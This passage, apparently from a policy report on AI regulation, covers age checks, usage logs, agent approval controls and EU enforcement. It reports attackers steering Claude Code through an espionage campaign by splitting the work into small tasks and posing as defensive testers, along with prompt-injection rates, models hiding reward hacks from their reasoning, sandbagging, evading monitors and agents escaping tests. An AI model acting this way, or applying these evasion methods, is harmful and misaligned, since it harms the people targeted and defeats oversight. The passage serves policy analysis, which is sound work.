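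The signal spares people from showing a document to every app, but it usually depends on the age someone entered when setting up the device. A child who uses a parent's tablet may therefore count as an adult. If an operator applies the protections for children to everyone instead of checking ages, adults will be limited to one hour per session and two hours per day until the operator actually knows they are adults.

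Georgia's rule is much narrower. The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* requires a "commercially reasonable" age check only before a user enters a mode that may generate sexually explicit content. The operator can use estimation, account information or, where necessary, an identity document. These duties begin on 1 July 2027. Colorado's age-verification duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Age verification requirement in Colorado Bill*. The Colorado General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation* describes the protections they support, which cover minors' data, safety and mental health.

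In China, providers of emotional interaction services must take measures to identify minors and move them to a minors' mode. Latham & Watkins notes that providers must also still follow an earlier regulation that requires real-identity verification. Adults there have therefore already lost much of the anonymity that is still being debated in the United States.

### The objection that everyone loses privacy

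A check meant to find children also collects information from adults. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, made this argument in November when it sued Vermont over a law on designing websites for minors (Sugue, 2026, *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law*). CCIA (2026), another industry group, argued similarly when it asked for a veto of Georgia's chatbot bill. It warned that whoever holds people's documents and biometric data becomes a prime target for thieves, and that officials might also obtain the data.

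In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that an attack on a contractor might have exposed identity photographs of about 70,000 users, some of whom had submitted them to appeal a decision about their age. The danger of theft depends heavily on what a company keeps, because deleted photographs can't be stolen. New York's rule of immediate deletion is therefore a good one, if someone checks that contractors follow it. Georgia bans the sale of age data and generally limits its retention to 24 hours, though the wording allows longer retention where another law does.

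A better design has a third party inspect the document and issue a digital token stating that its holder is over 18. The chatbot's operator sees the token but not the holder's name. If the third party can't see where people use their tokens, neither company can connect a person's identity with their conversations. New York's anonymous option allows this design. But people can lend each other tokens, and an anonymous token won't help anyone trace a user who later commits a crime.

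Losing anonymous access is a separate harm, because it can occur even if no data leaks. Someone who wants to ask a chatbot about an abusive husband or an embarrassing illness may give up if they have to show a passport. A promise to delete their data may not reassure them, since they can't verify it. Supporters of age checks reply that adults already show identification to buy alcohol. That comparison is weaker if the operator stores the conversation under the user's name, because a shop assistant who glances at a card keeps no record.

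### What the courts have decided

In June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify ages. The Court accepted that the law burdens adults, but treated proof of age as an ordinary way to enforce a lawful age limit. In *netchoice*, a collection of posts on the technology site Techdirt, Masnick and Gellis criticise the ruling for effectively overturning earlier decisions. They had warned that its effects would spread beyond pornography.

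Later rulings have mostly favoured the states. In June 2026 a federal appeals court sided with Ohio over its limits on minors' use of social media. But in the same month a judge blocked Nebraska's age verification and parental consent rules because they would probably violate the rights of users and companies (MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds*, 2026). In July the Supreme Court let Texas enforce a law that requires app stores to block downloads by minors without parental consent (Law360's *Supreme Court Lets Texas Age Verification Law Stand*). Critics quoted in *Supreme Court Lets Texas Enforce Law* (Cortright, 2026) say the law "deputizes app stores to police" minors' access to protected speech.

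The Eleventh Circuit, an appeals court covering Alabama, Florida and Georgia, has since allowed Florida to enforce its restrictions on children's social media (Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*). On 15 October it also rejected NetChoice's challenge to Georgia's law, which requires platforms to verify every user's age (Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law*, 2026, reproduces much of the opinion). NetChoice had asked the court to strike down the whole law, so it had to show that a substantial share of the law's applications were unconstitutional. The court ruled that NetChoice, which hadn't provided a full list of its members covered by the law, had too little evidence to show this. It didn't decide whether the age checks violate free speech.

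The court also left open whether the phrase "commercially reasonable" is too vague. A lower court had found that it was, but the appeals court set that finding aside because NetChoice had never made the argument. Georgia's chatbot law uses the same phrase, and a chatbot company could make the argument itself.

None of these cases directly concerned chatbots. Georgia's chatbot law should be relatively easy to defend because it requires age checks only for sexual content, much like the Texas law on pornography sites. New York's law is more vulnerable because it requires a check before a chatbot may give a personal opinion or remember earlier conversations. The option to stay anonymous should help New York argue that the burden on adults is small.

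NetChoice has also sued over New York's SAFE for Kids Act, a social media law (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). The chatbot law's approved checking methods come from that act, but its own default methods would still apply if a court blocked the act's rules.

### Identity checks for biology and cybersecurity

For dangerous capabilities, a customer's identity and work matter more than their age. Defenders search for software flaws much as attackers do, and legitimate virologists ask questions that would be alarming from a terrorist. A developer that refuses all such requests fails customers doing useful work. A restricted-access programme checks customers, then gives those it approves looser filters or a model that the public can't use.

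In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify themselves with a government identity document before using some of its more advanced models through the API. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, in which individuals verify their identity and companies can apply on behalf of whole teams. It expanded the programme that April and gave some vetted defenders a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber.

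Anthropic was more restrictive with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. In April 2026 it withheld the model from general release and offered it through Project Glasswing to several large companies, including Apple and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations. Both developers also exempt vetted scientists from their biology filters.

Developers use identity documents, an employer's details and sometimes a description of the work to decide how much access to give a user. Their launch announcements gave no error rates for this vetting. Such a rate would be hard to measure, because a genuine researcher with bad intentions would pass every identity check. Criminals can also steal or rent an approved account. The main advantages are that a banned customer can't immediately return with a new email address and that investigators have a name to start from.

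The check is weaker when another firm's app stands between the developer and the user. The developer may know the start-up behind a role-play app very well but nothing about the person typing. OpenAI lets app firms attach a scrambled identifier for each user to their requests. If the start-up uses this feature, OpenAI can block one abusive user without shutting down the whole app.

### What a usage log contains and who can read it

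A full usage log records the account, time, network address, model version, instructions, messages and replies. For an agent, it also records each tool used and the result. Filters may add a score for suspected misuse. Who can collect all this depends on how people reach the model.

| Route | Who can log the conversation | Who can identify the user |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own chat app | The developer | The developer |
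| Other firms' apps, through the API | The developer and the app firm | Usually only the app firm |
| Downloadable weights | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy |
| Internal use | The developer | The developer |

Companies largely choose how long to keep logs. In 2025 OpenAI generally kept API logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but let approved customers opt for no retention. When Anthropic flagged a conversation for breaking its rules, it kept the conversation for up to two years and the associated safety scores for up to seven. A short retention period protects ordinary users, but an investigator who learns of a crime after six weeks may find that the logs have been deleted.

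Company staff can read some conversations when they investigate abuse, police can demand others, and opponents in a lawsuit may get access too. In May 2025 a court hearing newspapers' copyright claims ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted. That duty ended in September, but the court later ordered the company to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Users who relied on OpenAI's deletion policy had no say in these orders.

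### What the law requires companies to record

The EU's AI Act has detailed logging rules, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control medical devices. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can spot risks and monitor how it works. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely by their bodies or faces. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

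Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Authorities can obtain a provider's logs by making a reasoned request. The July 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A general chatbot normally isn't high-risk, so these articles won't require its provider to log conversations even after those dates.

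Engineers may also put little care into a log they think exists for inspectors. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, worked through the AI Act's requirements with the developers of a small start-up. The developers prioritized duties that helped users or their own work, and saw verification duties as box-ticking. A log that also helps engineers find bugs is more likely to be complete.

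China ties records more closely to intervention. Providers of emotional interaction services must keep network logs for at least six months, the minimum under the Cybersecurity Law. They must encrypt users' conversations and let users copy or delete them. Their safety assessments must cover users' ages, how long people use the service and how the provider handles emergencies. Provincial regulators review the assessment reports every year. A provider that discovers a major safety risk must act, for example by restricting functions or suspending the service, and keep the relevant records.

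California's yearly reports on crisis referrals contain much less. Operators must tell a state office how many referrals they made and what protections they have against suicidal ideation, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2023 (Wicks)*. The state will publish the data. The California Legislature's *SB 243* bars the reports from including user identifiers or anything else the law doesn't list. This protects privacy but makes the count hard to interpret. A count of 5,000 referrals could come from a detector that works well or from one that catches a tenth of the people at risk. Georgia will require operators to publish a similar count themselves, while Colorado operators will report on their crisis protocols to the attorney general, who will post the data (BillTrack50's *HB26-1263* (2026)).

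SB 1119 adds a duty to preserve some conversations for at least three years, but its wording leaves a gap. An operator that sees a credible and imminent threat of self-harm by a child can notify a linked parent or connect the child to a crisis line. It must preserve the conversations once it notifies the parent, or once it knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of them. An operator that chose the crisis line could therefore delete the record before learning of a death.

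### How Anthropic found a spying campaign

Anthropic's report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an unusually well-documented case of organised misuse. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in accounts using Claude Code, its programming agent. Over the next ten days it determined the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

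The records showed an attack on about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. People chose the targets and built software that directed Claude through each stage. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. At its peak the system made thousands of requests, often several per second, much faster than a human team could work.

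The attackers hid their purpose by splitting the work into small technical tasks and telling Claude that it was helping a security firm with defensive tests. Almost any one of those requests could have come from a real tester. The sustained pattern eventually led to their detection, but by then they had broken into a small number of targets. Anthropic could see how they used Claude, but not everything they did elsewhere. Its records also needed checking, because Claude sometimes told the attackers it had obtained working passwords when it hadn't.

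The records did not prevent the first break-ins, but they helped Anthropic trace the campaign, warn victims and improve its detectors. Anthropic also began developing earlier warnings of autonomous attacks.

### When attackers split the work further

A more careful group could spread its requests over many accounts. Suppose a detector alerts staff when one account makes 1,000 suspicious requests in a day. An attacker who needs 5,000 can use ten accounts for 500 each and never trigger it. The developer can look for signs such as accounts that share a payment card, network address or piece of code, or that probe the same company. Identity checks help because verified accounts are harder to obtain in bulk.

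Splitting work between services is harder to detect. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed that an attacker can give difficult but innocent-looking steps to a strong model and the openly malicious ones to a weaker model with fewer safeguards. The strong model's developer sees only ordinary programming questions. If the weaker model runs on the attacker's own computer, no company has a log of the malicious steps.

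Developers can partly close this gap by sharing warning signs. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. They can share the network addresses and malicious code used in an attack without sharing customers' conversations. That helps when an attacker uses several large services, though each company can share only what it has noticed.

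### Acting before the harm

Correctly flagging an account may not prevent harm. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user in British Columbia whose ChatGPT conversations had raised concerns about violence. Staff considered telling the police but decided the case did not meet the company's threshold of a credible and imminent threat. In February 2026 the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI then found that the killer had opened a second account after the ban, and changed its criteria for contacting police.

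No one can know whether a call in June would have prevented the attack, and a lower threshold would also mean more false alarms. But the ban did little beyond closing one account. Records help people trace misuse and correct safeguards, but they prevent harm only if someone acts on them in time. The AI Act's rule that companies keep logs for six months does not require anyone to read a suspicious entry within a day. For cases like this one, a deadline for human review of the most serious flags would be more useful than a longer retention period.

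## User controls over AI agents that take actions

A chatbot's bad advice usually does no harm until someone follows it. An AI agent can act on its own mistake, deleting a file or sending a payment within seconds, before anyone reads a log. People therefore need to control an agent while it works. They do this through its interface, where they can see what the agent is about to do, approve or refuse the action, and stop the agent if something goes wrong.

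### Six controls that a law could require

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, propose regulating agents' user interfaces directly. They examined 22 systems, including OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and several research prototypes, and grouped the controls they found into six patterns. One of their precedents is the legal requirement for an unsubscribe button in marketing emails. The button is easy to add, but it works only if the sender keeps a list of people who have opted out and checks it before each mailing. Requiring a control in an agent's interface could similarly force developers to change the underlying system.

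| Control | What it needs underneath | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Visible plans and actions | A record of each step, and reasoning that matches what the model did | The reasoning misleads, or there is too much to read |
| Control transfer: the user can pause, stop or take over | Software that can halt safely partway through a task | The agent stops after paying but before booking |
| Watch mode: the user must supervise work on sensitive sites | Reliable detection of sensitive pages, and limits on what the agent captures there | The software misses a bank's page, or the user looks at the screen without paying attention |
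| User-set rules, such as "ask before spending money" | A check of every action against the rules | The rule is ambiguous, or a malicious rule switches off a safeguard |
| Editable memory | Memory that people can read, and software that really stops using deleted entries | The company hides the page deep in a menu |
| Sandbox with displayed health | An isolated environment, and monitoring for leaks out of it | A poor measure shows a healthy sandbox after the agent has got out |

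A sandbox is a sealed-off part of a computer where an agent can work without affecting anything else. Many products show users that the agent is in a sandbox, but few report whether the sandbox is still sealed. Feng and colleagues would regulate this reporting first, because companies have little commercial reason to provide it. Most developers, by contrast, already display an agent's plans because customers like to see them.

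The study compares watch mode with Tesla's driver assistance, which requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but can't make them concentrate. The same doubt applies to any control that depends on the user's attention. The study describes what products offered in 2025 and did not test whether any of the six controls made users safer.

### A code change from request to reversal

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident among the company's own staff that shows where a person can still prevent harm. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project in which programmers try out changes. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

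The user could most easily have prevented the harm by naming the branches in the request. If the agent had presented a plan first, the words "on the shared server" might have alerted the user. A sandbox could safely have let the agent list the branches, since that step changed nothing. The delete command affected other people's work, and a permission prompt before it ran would have been the last chance to prevent all of the harm. That prompt would have been much more useful if it showed how many branches would be deleted and whose they were, instead of only a line of code.

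Once the command runs, a stop button helps only if the agent deletes the branches one at a time. After that, the user has to restore the deleted branches, which is possible if a colleague still has copies. Other mistakes are harder to undo. In another incident on Anthropic's list, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token, which works like a password, to an internal computing cluster. Deleting the upload doesn't prove that nobody copied the token, so the safe response is to cancel the token.

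People have more time to review ordinary code edits, because these normally stay in draft until someone merges them into the main version. OpenAI has an automated reviewer check every proposed change before the merge. That kind of review wouldn't cover deleting a branch, because a deletion isn't a proposed change to the code.

### How carefully people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its requests to carry out individual actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents. A plan comes once and describes a whole task, whereas permission requests can arrive hundreds of times a day. Most of these requests are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

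In an experiment described in the same article, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An automatic check, in which a separate model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

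The testers refused only six commands that the automatic check had allowed. Adding human review of every action to the automatic check would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped by about half a percentage point, to 89.6% (943 commands). The testers had no data of their own at risk, and professionals protecting their company's systems might well do better, but they would have to do about six times better to match the automatic check.

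Users also manually approve fewer actions as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied usage when manual approval was still the default. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%. But according to Blockchain News, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to step in when something looks wrong instead of checking each step. That can work well while someone is watching, but it offers little protection when the agent runs unattended overnight.

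### Automatic approval

Both leading coding agents now have an option to approve most actions automatically instead of asking the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, a paper by OpenAI staff (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), describes the version in Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex works inside a sandbox, and when it needs to do something outside, a second agent reviews the request. If the reviewer refuses, Codex has to find a safer method or stop and ask the user.

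In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped for the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone 720 times.

Anthropic made its automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. In October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. The company has a commercial interest in interrupting users less, and it reports that business customers who use the check complete about 25% more code changes. But manual approval was already failing, since a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests.

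Automatic checks also miss some unauthorised actions. An earlier version of Anthropic's check let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent exceeded its instructions. In these misses, it usually detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases of agents exceeding their instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer should not count as protection against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox.

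The underlying model can affect a user's risk more than the approval setting does. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file so that an agent follows them instead of the user's. A testing firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 720 such attacks on several models. Without approval checks, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's automatic reviewer reduced the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol to 5.83%, still far above the rate for Anthropic's models without checks. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer, so the gap may have narrowed.

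### Whether displayed reasoning can be trusted

Someone deciding whether to approve an agent's action may rely on the reasoning it displays. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested how complete such reasoning is. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%.

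The researchers also trained models on tasks whose scoring had a flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of these tests they mentioned it in their reasoning in under 2% of cases. A user reading the reasoning would have seen a plausible argument for the wrong answer and no sign of the flaw that led to it.

Displayed reasoning is more informative when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out the steps. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that the models it tested could hide a difficult forbidden task from a monitor only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people. A complicated scheme to move money through several accounts would therefore probably leave traces in the reasoning, but a small choice,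 such as preferring one shop because of hidden text on its website, might not.

Both studies used models from 2025, so the percentages may be quite different now. Users may also see less of a model's reasoning than the researchers did. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it hid the full reasoning and showed users a summary written by a model.

Anthropic designed its automatic check to read the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. When Anthropic included the explanations and the results of earlier actions, the check became worse at catching agents that had gone too far. A legal duty to make agents transparent should therefore start with their actions. Ordinary software can record the command, the recipient and the amount without relying on the model's own account.

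### China's rules on agents

China has written more rules specifically about agents than the EU or the United States. On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and two other government bodies issued policy opinions, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) translates in full. Point 6 divides decisions into those reserved for the user, those that need the user's authorisation and those an agent may make alone. Users must keep the right to know what an agent does autonomously and have the final say over it, and agents must not go beyond what users have authorised.

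The opinions don't assign particular actions to the three groups. It is also unclear what a final say means once an agent has acted. In practice, a company would have to let users set limits beforehand, stop the agent partway or reverse what it did.

The opinions also call for traceable records in important uses and stronger joint review by people and machines. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide which uses to permit and can require filings, tests and product recalls. The opinions leave entertainment and office agents mainly to self-assessment and industry rules. They set policy for officials and companies, and point 6 carries no penalty.

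Payments have the most detailed rules so far. Economic Daily, a state newspaper, describes a user asking a phone for a two o'clock film ticket and an iced coffee. Within seconds, the agent chooses a seat, compares prices and places the orders. On 24 August, the Payment and Clearing Association of China, guided by the central bank, issued a convention for its members on such payments. According to *严防越权支付行为，探索建立KYA机制* (Zhang, 2026), members should verify that the user really wants to pay, agree clear limits on the agent's authority and cap transactions. They should also explore keeping tamper-proof records of the user's authorisation, the model's decision and the payment instruction to help settle later disputes.

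An industry association's self-regulatory convention requires that users have an easy way to switch agent payments off, according to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Before members let agents start payments on their own, they should notify the association and prepare human support and a way to roll back. Some of the convention's controls would work even if the user and the model both failed. For example, if a bank caps an agent's spending at 200 yuan a day, a user who approves everything without reading can lose no more than that each day.

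On 1 July, China's cybersecurity standards committee published a guideline on deploying and using agents (USITO, *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*). Later that month, it consulted on drafts about AI browsers and interactions between agents. In November, 20 organisations including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent signed another voluntary convention. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight broad measures, such as protecting users and improving security, none of which specifically mentions a stop button.

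### Binding duties to provide a stop or an approval

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a stop control, but only for high-risk systems. The people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and the provider must help them stay aware that they may rely on it too much. For remote biometric identification, at least two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

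Like the logging rules for high-risk systems, these duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. An agent that writes code or buys cinema tickets normally isn't high-risk, so these duties won't cover it. The Act requires such an agent to identify itself as an AI but otherwise sets few requirements for its controls.

An older EU rule on payments may protect shoppers more. It requires banks to have customers authenticate most online payments with a code tied to the exact amount and payee. An agent can fill the basket, but the customer still has to confirm the payment unless an exemption applies, such as the one for some payments under €30. The rule binds the bank, so the protection doesn't depend on how well the agent is designed.

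Elsewhere governments have relied mostly on guidance. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from a group of national cybersecurity agencies, recommends that a person sign off high-impact actions and that the system's designers decide which actions those are, according to CyberScoop. Giving designers that decision is sensible because an agent that decides when to ask for approval could leave out the cases that matter most. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends that agents always work in sandboxes, digit.fyi reports.

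### When nobody can read the requests

The strongest argument for regulating the interface is that some controls can't work unless the company changes the underlying system. For example, a regulator can press "stop" in the middle of a purchase and check whether the agent halts and whether it leaves a half-finished order. To pass this test, a company may have to redesign how its agent hands work to other programs. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. If so, lawmakers can reasonably ask developers to leave people some control even as models improve.

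Approval is a weaker safeguard, especially for agents that work for hours or in large teams. Suppose 50 agents each take 200 actions an hour, and actions are sent for approval in the same proportions as in OpenAI's sample. Under manual approval, their supervisor would get 720 requests an hour, or one every five seconds, which is too many for anyone to review properly. With automatic review, about three an hour would reach the supervisor, who could consider each one carefully.

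When one agent delegates a task to another, the second receives the instruction as if it came from the user, so an action that nobody requested can look authorised. Anthropic's check therefore reviews the task when the first agent delegates it, and reviews the second agent's actions again before that agent returns its results. When Claude Code runs without a screen on which to ask a person, it shuts the process down after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total.

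A badly written approval requirement could make users less safe. If a law required a person to approve every action, companies might have to replace a check that caught 89% of dangerous commands with human approval, which caught 13.6%. Such a law could also shift blame to users, since a company could point out that the customer had approved the command that deleted their files.

Lawmakers would do better to require working stop controls, sandboxes and spending limits, which don't depend on someone reading hundreds of approval prompts. They could reserve human approval for a few actions that are hard to reverse, such as large payments, publishing private data and deleting shared files. Companies could show that the approvals work by planting dangerous requests among the prompts, as Anthropic did, and reporting how many their users catch. A model automatically checks all other actions, so a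 regulator would need to know how often it fails.

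## Duties on the model: testing, mitigation and security

Users and app firms cannot easily find out how often a model fails. The developer is better placed to do so because it has the weights, the training records and the computers to run thousands of tests. Laws therefore require developers to look for dangerous abilities and bad behavior in their models, reduce any they find and guard the weights. These duties mainly concern the fifth, sixth and seventh safety properties: dangerous capabilities are absent or withheld, the model behaves as well when unobserved as when observed, and the weights are secure.

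### What the EU requires, step by step

The EU has the most demanding version of these duties. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a company whose general-purpose model has systemic risk must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware that holds it.

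The practical detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts wrote in 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show another way that it meets Article 55. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign the code.

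The process starts when a provider notifies the Commission, which it must do within two weeks of its model reaching the compute threshold or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing far ahead, so the notice can arrive well before training ends.

The provider then writes a framework that explains how it will judge risks and divides each risk into tiers, usually by what a model can do. One tier might be "gives a novice substantial help in making a known biological weapon". Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. They must also look for others.

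Tests show which tier a model has reached. A capability test measures what a model can do when testers try hard to draw out its abilities, for example by asking it to break into a practice network. A behaviour test measures what it tends to do, such as whether it deceives the user when a task goes badly. Under the code, testers should use the tools and tricks a real attacker would have, because a weaker attempt makes a model look safer than it is. They must also consider whether the model is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging.

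A provider can reduce a risk in the model's weights by removing dangerous texts from the training data or training the model to refuse. It can also add filters or release the model to a few customers first. Under the code, it may go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, with a margin in case a safeguard fails.

The provider must state which attackers it intends to keep away from the model's weights, including its own staff and outsiders who don't work for a state. Common measures are encryption, a short list of people with access, and a limit on how fast data can leave the machines. Such a limit is simple and can greatly slow a theft. A model with 200 billion weights of one byte each takes up 200 gigabytes, which a thief with a connection of 100 megabits per second could copy in about four and a half hours. If the machines can send out only one megabit per second, which is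 still about 125,000 characters of text each second, the copy takes more than 18 days and staff have a good chance of noticing.

The provider reports all this to the Commission's AI Office, normally by the time of release. The public gets at most a summary. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless the model resembles one the provider has already shown to be safe, or the provider has searched publicly and found nobody qualified.

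### Outcomes and plans

California's SB 53 covers similar duties, but it mostly requires large developers to publish a plan and follow it. New York's amended RAISE Act will require much the same once it takes effect.

| Step | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold, or of knowing it will | No notice of a new model before release |
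| Risk assessment | Must cover systemic risks, including four that the code names | The company publishes how it assesses catastrophic risks |
| Tests | State-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing | The company chooses and describes them |
| Mitigation | Required; under the code, release only if the remaining risk is acceptable | The company chooses and describes it |
| Weights | Adequate cybersecurity | The company describes how it protects unreleased weights |
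| Publication | Full reports to the AI Office, summaries for the public where needed | The plan, and a report on each new model |
| Outside review | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | The company describes any use it makes of them |

Suppose a developer's plan allows release if a model gives useful answers to no more than 20 of 100 questions about making a virus more dangerous, and its new model gives 15. Under SB 53 the developer can release the model because it followed its own plan. California's attorney general could act if the true number was 25, or if the developer lied about the result, but could not object that 20 is too many. The AI Office could object to that limit, and might find that the test falls short of the state of the art or that the developer needs a stronger filter even at 15 useful answers.

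The EU's standard isn't a fixed level of safety either. The law uses words such as "adequate", and each company proposes its own tiers under the code. The difference is that a regulator can reject the proposal. Customers, journalists and rival developers can compare published plans and complain about a weak one, which they can't do with the EU's confidential reports.

New York's original RAISE Act came closer to requiring an outcome. It banned a developer from deploying a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the 2026 amendments dropped the ban. Courts routinely apply the word "unreasonable" to drivers and doctors, though developers could fairly object that nobody had defined it for AI models. Without the ban, a developer with a poor but honest plan can comply fully with both state laws.

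### The AI Office's first four months of enforcement

The Commission has been able to enforce the EU's duties on models since 2 August 2026, after a first year in which it could only ask for cooperation. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers the AI Office can use in sequence. It can demand documents. If those are not enough, or if its panel of independent scientists raises an alarm, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the model's API and source code. It can then require the provider to comply, add safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model. At that stage, the provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. The Commission can impose fines at any point in the process.

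The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the office's preferred first tool. The office expects, if anything, to hold more of them, and plans to use its formal powers where dialogue isn't enough.

The office soon used the mildest one. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE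 réclame des informations* (2026) reports that they went to dozens of companies.

The EU AI Office sent further information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after agents running on their models broke into other organisations' computers during the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI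 Act Newsletter #115*.

By late November, the only enforcement steps that had become public were requests for information. Uuk describes an open letter in which three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to go further, with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, such as how much compute they used or how a test turned out. The office can check such a claim only if it has people who can repeat the test.

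The AI Office has few staff to test models. In July a Commission official told Soares that it employed 145 people, with 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget. Christoph reports that the group Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Developers work fast by comparison. A public tracker of safety tests lists three Gemini 4 models from Google dated between 10 and 18 November. The office will have to choose a few models to test thoroughly and accept most other reports without checking them.

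Developers of large models know who their regulator is. National authorities enforce most of the EU's interface duties, however, and by March 2026 only eight member states had named the contact point that the Act required by August 2025, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

### How much behaviour varies between models

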